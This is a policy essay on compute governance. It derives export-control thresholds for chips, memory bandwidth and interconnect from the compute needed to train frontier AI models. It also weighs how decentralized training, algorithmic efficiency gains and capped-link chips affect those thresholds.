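The copies diverge while they train separately, so averaging them loses some of what they learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss of quality as a tradeoff for less communication. The loss grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one copy to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the training compute by a third. If that trend continues, training 133 copies on 183 H100s each would take about 2.6 times as much compute as training an equally good model on a single cluster.

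A builder would therefore prefer a few large sites. With eight sites, each would need about 4,600 H100s to finish in 120 days. If the sites exchanged corrections every 100 steps, each would need a connection of about 13 gigabits per second. Each would draw about 6.4 megawatts, less than the 10 megawatts at which the satellite search became reliable.

The evidence comes from much smaller runs:

| Run | Parameters | Operations (6ND) | Exchanges between copies | Score on MMLU |
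|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Every 100 steps, at 8 bits | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | Every step, compressed | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Every 30 steps, compressed | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2, trained in one cluster | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | Conventional | 65.5% |

Each MMLU question has four possible answers, so Consilience did no better than guessing. The scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes training the third model over ordinary internet connections with volunteers who could join and leave at any time. That model beat K2 on three of seven tests and lost on the other four, all by fairly small margins. The two models had different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of slow links, but it does rule out a large penalty at this scale.

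The compression in that run is easy to reproduce. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 corrections, each as a 2-bit value with a 12-bit label for its position. That takes 896 bits, compared with 131,072 for the full set at 32 bits each, a 146-fold reduction. Each upload was therefore about 2 gigabytes instead of 288. The participant kept the corrections it had not sent and added them to later ones. Participants also had to download one another's corrections, so traffic would grow with the number of participants.

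In a more controlled test at Google, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*) trained the same 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, both by the conventional method and with eight separate copies. The copies exchanged one of 24 fragments of the model at each step and never waited for a slow or broken copy. They used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training, and the model averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for the conventional one. The method also matched conventional training in smaller runs of up to 9 billion parameters.

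In another experiment, the team trained one model on two types of Google's AI chips. The slowest copies ran at least 18% behind the fastest, but the result was still about as good as when every copy waited for the others. This matters for the chip entry as well as the links, because a builder could combine uncontrolled chips with any older or smuggled ones it can find.

The largest of these runs, Covenant-72B, used about one two-hundredth of the 10^26-operation threshold, and Google's main comparison used less than a three-thousandth. Epoch AI nevertheless expects that developers could combine known techniques to train at frontier scale over the internet, but it doubts that volunteers could gather enough chips this decade. The largest active network it found in December 2025 would have needed about three and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, although such projects had grown about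 twentyfold a year since 2020.

Large cloud companies also use distributed training to join up their own distant data centres, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish them from volunteers in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen such sites. Shilov reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networking between regions for this purpose. Such equipment is becoming an ordinary commercial product, so a list-maker could less easily treat it as a sign of a secret training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers may also deliberately arrange their hardware to stay below the size at which rules apply.

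### Less compute for the same capability

Unlike the weight of a crude nuclear weapon, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, as developers find better model designs, data and training methods. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Starting from a model that takes 10^26 operations today, the two ends of that range give very different futures:

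| | Falling 3-fold a year: operations | H100s for 120 days | Falling 60-fold a year: operations | H100s for 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 24,400 | 10^26 | 24,400 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 8,100 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 410 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2,700 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 |

The range is wide partly because researchers measure different things. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) check their estimate by choosing a capability level and looking for models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. They fit a line if they find at least three such models. The estimate of 60 is for catching up with a capability already demonstrated, which is easier than reaching it first. That may be the more relevant rate for an export control, since the restricted country is usually the one catching up.

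*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the Marin team's new recipe, in which only part of the model works on each token, was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the team's earlier one, and 3.6 times as efficient on its actual hardware. A threshold that counts operations would probably miss the larger gain, because a model that once took 10^26 operations would now take about 1.5 × 10^25.

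*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the better balance between parameters and tokens that Chinchilla introduced. If that pattern continues, a small secret project would gain less from new methods than the headline rates suggest.

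Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that hardware limits still serve a purpose as compute requirements fall. They reason that the same advances help developers with more compute, who stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defence, so governments need only control the moving frontier. This argument is good if the list is meant to preserve a lead. But if a capability is dangerous in itself, that lead is less reassuring, and the limits have to fall as training takes less compute.

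The component limits would fall at different rates. If the compute needed falls by a factor of nine, the chip limit also falls by a factor of nine. Under the 20-token rule, the number of parameters falls only by the square root of that factor, so the memory needed falls by a factor of three.

### Reinforcement learning and use after training

The calculation so far treats the whole run as pretraining at 40% utilisation. During reinforcement learning the model also has to generate text, which uses the chips much less efficiently. If a tenth of the 10^26 operations went into generation at 5% utilisation, the run would need about 41,000 H100s, 1.7 times as many as before. A hardware limit derived from pretraining alone would then cover some clusters too small to reach the threshold in time.

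Generation is also easy to move elsewhere. The chips that generate answers can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they need only occasional updates. Sending all 0.91 trillion parameters once an hour, at 8 bits each, takes about 2 gigabits per second, and the answers sent back are far smaller. Volunteers further trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in this way. According to Epoch AI, generating answers used four times as much compute as updating the model.

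This part of the work does give a basis for a limit on memory bandwidth. Suppose generation takes 10^25 operations, spread over 120 days on a separate set of 100,000 chips. Each chip must then perform about 9.6 trillion operations per second. With 8-bit parameters, a chip performs two operations for each byte it reads and each answer it is working on. If it works on four long answers at once:

9.6 × 10^12 ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 1,200 GB/s

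With 16 answers at once, 300 GB/s would be enough. The result depends at least as much on how engineers organise the work as on the training threshold.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it work on a problem for longer, and those operations don't count toward the training total. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. No entry derived from a training run can restrict a cluster that small.

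### Sample entries

The figures above are enough to draft an entry for each component:

| Component | Sample entry | Main premise | Review by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Processors with a TPP of at least 3,800 | Nobody can run more than 100,000 chips as one cluster | June 2027 |
| Memory | Processors with total memory bandwidth of at least 1,200 GB/s | 100,000 chips generate text for 120 days, four answers at a time | December 2027 |
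| Interconnect | Processors with a TPP of at least 380 and links of at least 290 GB/s to other processors | Eight chips share each layer, and fast links let a million chips work together | June 2027 |

The chip entry would cover many harmless buyers. A laboratory with 100 A100s would need about 250 years to perform 10^26 operations, and the entry also covers gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. It would miss the H20, although 163,000 H20s at two linked sites could complete the run in time. Assuming 8-bit training instead would halve the limit to about 1,900, which would cover the H20. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the same derivation will give a limit of about 2,200 by June 2027, which would also cover the H20, so this entry needs a review within six months.

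The memory entry covers finished chips, because the existing US limit on bandwidth density already covers loose stacks of HBM. Its limit of 1,200 GB/s would wrongly cover the fastest gaming cards, as well as processors that scientists use for simulations. It would also miss slower chips that work on more answers at once. A later review date is reasonable because memory bandwidth takes more than three years to double, but a change in how developers generate text could make the figure obsolete sooner.

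The TPP condition in the interconnect entry excludes network switches. The figure of 380 comes from dividing the total of 386 million among a million chips. The entry would cover the H20, which has 900 GB/s links, and some server processors whose general-purpose connections total about 1,000 GB/s. It would miss chips with slower links, which a builder could still use by dividing the model into blocks of layers.

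I have left out a sample entry for links between copies because it would cover products that are too common. If the copies exchange data every 100 steps, the derived threshold is 8.6 gigabits per second, which would cover the 10-gigabit equipment found in many offices. If they communicated even less, the entry would have to cover slower and more common products.

### Chips with capped external links

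A list can also exempt chips that manufacturers have made less useful for training. Suppose a chip above the TPP limit is exempt if it comes in a sealed group of no more than eight, with at most 1 terabyte of memory in total. The chips keep fast links to each other, but the manufacturer permanently limits the group's external connections to 0.25 GB/s (2 gigabits per second).

A copy of the 0.91-trillion-parameter model would occupy 23 such groups of H100s, each with its own block of layers. To finish in 120 days, each copy would have to process about 13,200 tokens a second. A typical group would then exchange about 2.6 GB/s with its two neighbours. That is ten times what the cap allows, so under the cap the run would take more than three years.

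Running a model would remain practical, because text takes up only a few bytes per token and loading a 500-gigabyte model over a capped link would take about half an hour. This exemption limits only the links that join servers into a cluster, whereas the 2022 US rule mainly limited the links inside a server.

The premise is that the model is too large for one group. Eight H100s can hold the training state of a 40-billion-parameter model, so copies of a model that size could train in separate groups and exchange corrections by DiLoCo. The limits on group size and memory therefore matter as much as the cap. A rack of 72 B300s has about 20 terabytes of memory, enough for a full copy of the larger model. A cap on the rack's outside links would hardly slow a run that exchanged corrections every few hundred steps.

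Better compression could also defeat the cap. Epoch AI describes work by the company Pluralis that cut the traffic between blocks of layers by a factor of up to 100 in a model with 8 billion parameters. If that works for much larger models, the 2.6 GB/s would fall well below the limit. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post on similar restrictions, gives a guess that developers would need at least a year to work around them, unless AI speeds up the research, and expresses doubt about whether a workaround is possible at all. Given how much AI now contributes to AI research, officials should review the exemption by June 2027, together with the chip entry.

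The exemption would wrongly permit chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning, since that work needs little outside bandwidth. Universities that want to train larger models would also have to apply for a licence for chips without the cap.

The cap would also have to resist tampering. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters that track traffic over its links, and that engineers could add a maximum to them. But these counters are meant for finding faults and can be changed through the chip's own software. A manufacturer could instead leave out the physical connections, so that a buyer would have to rebuild the hardware to remove the cap. Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder measure for consumer chips, a small tax on high-bandwidth networking. Most gamers would not miss the feature, but cards without it would be less useful to anyone buying in bulk to build a cluster.
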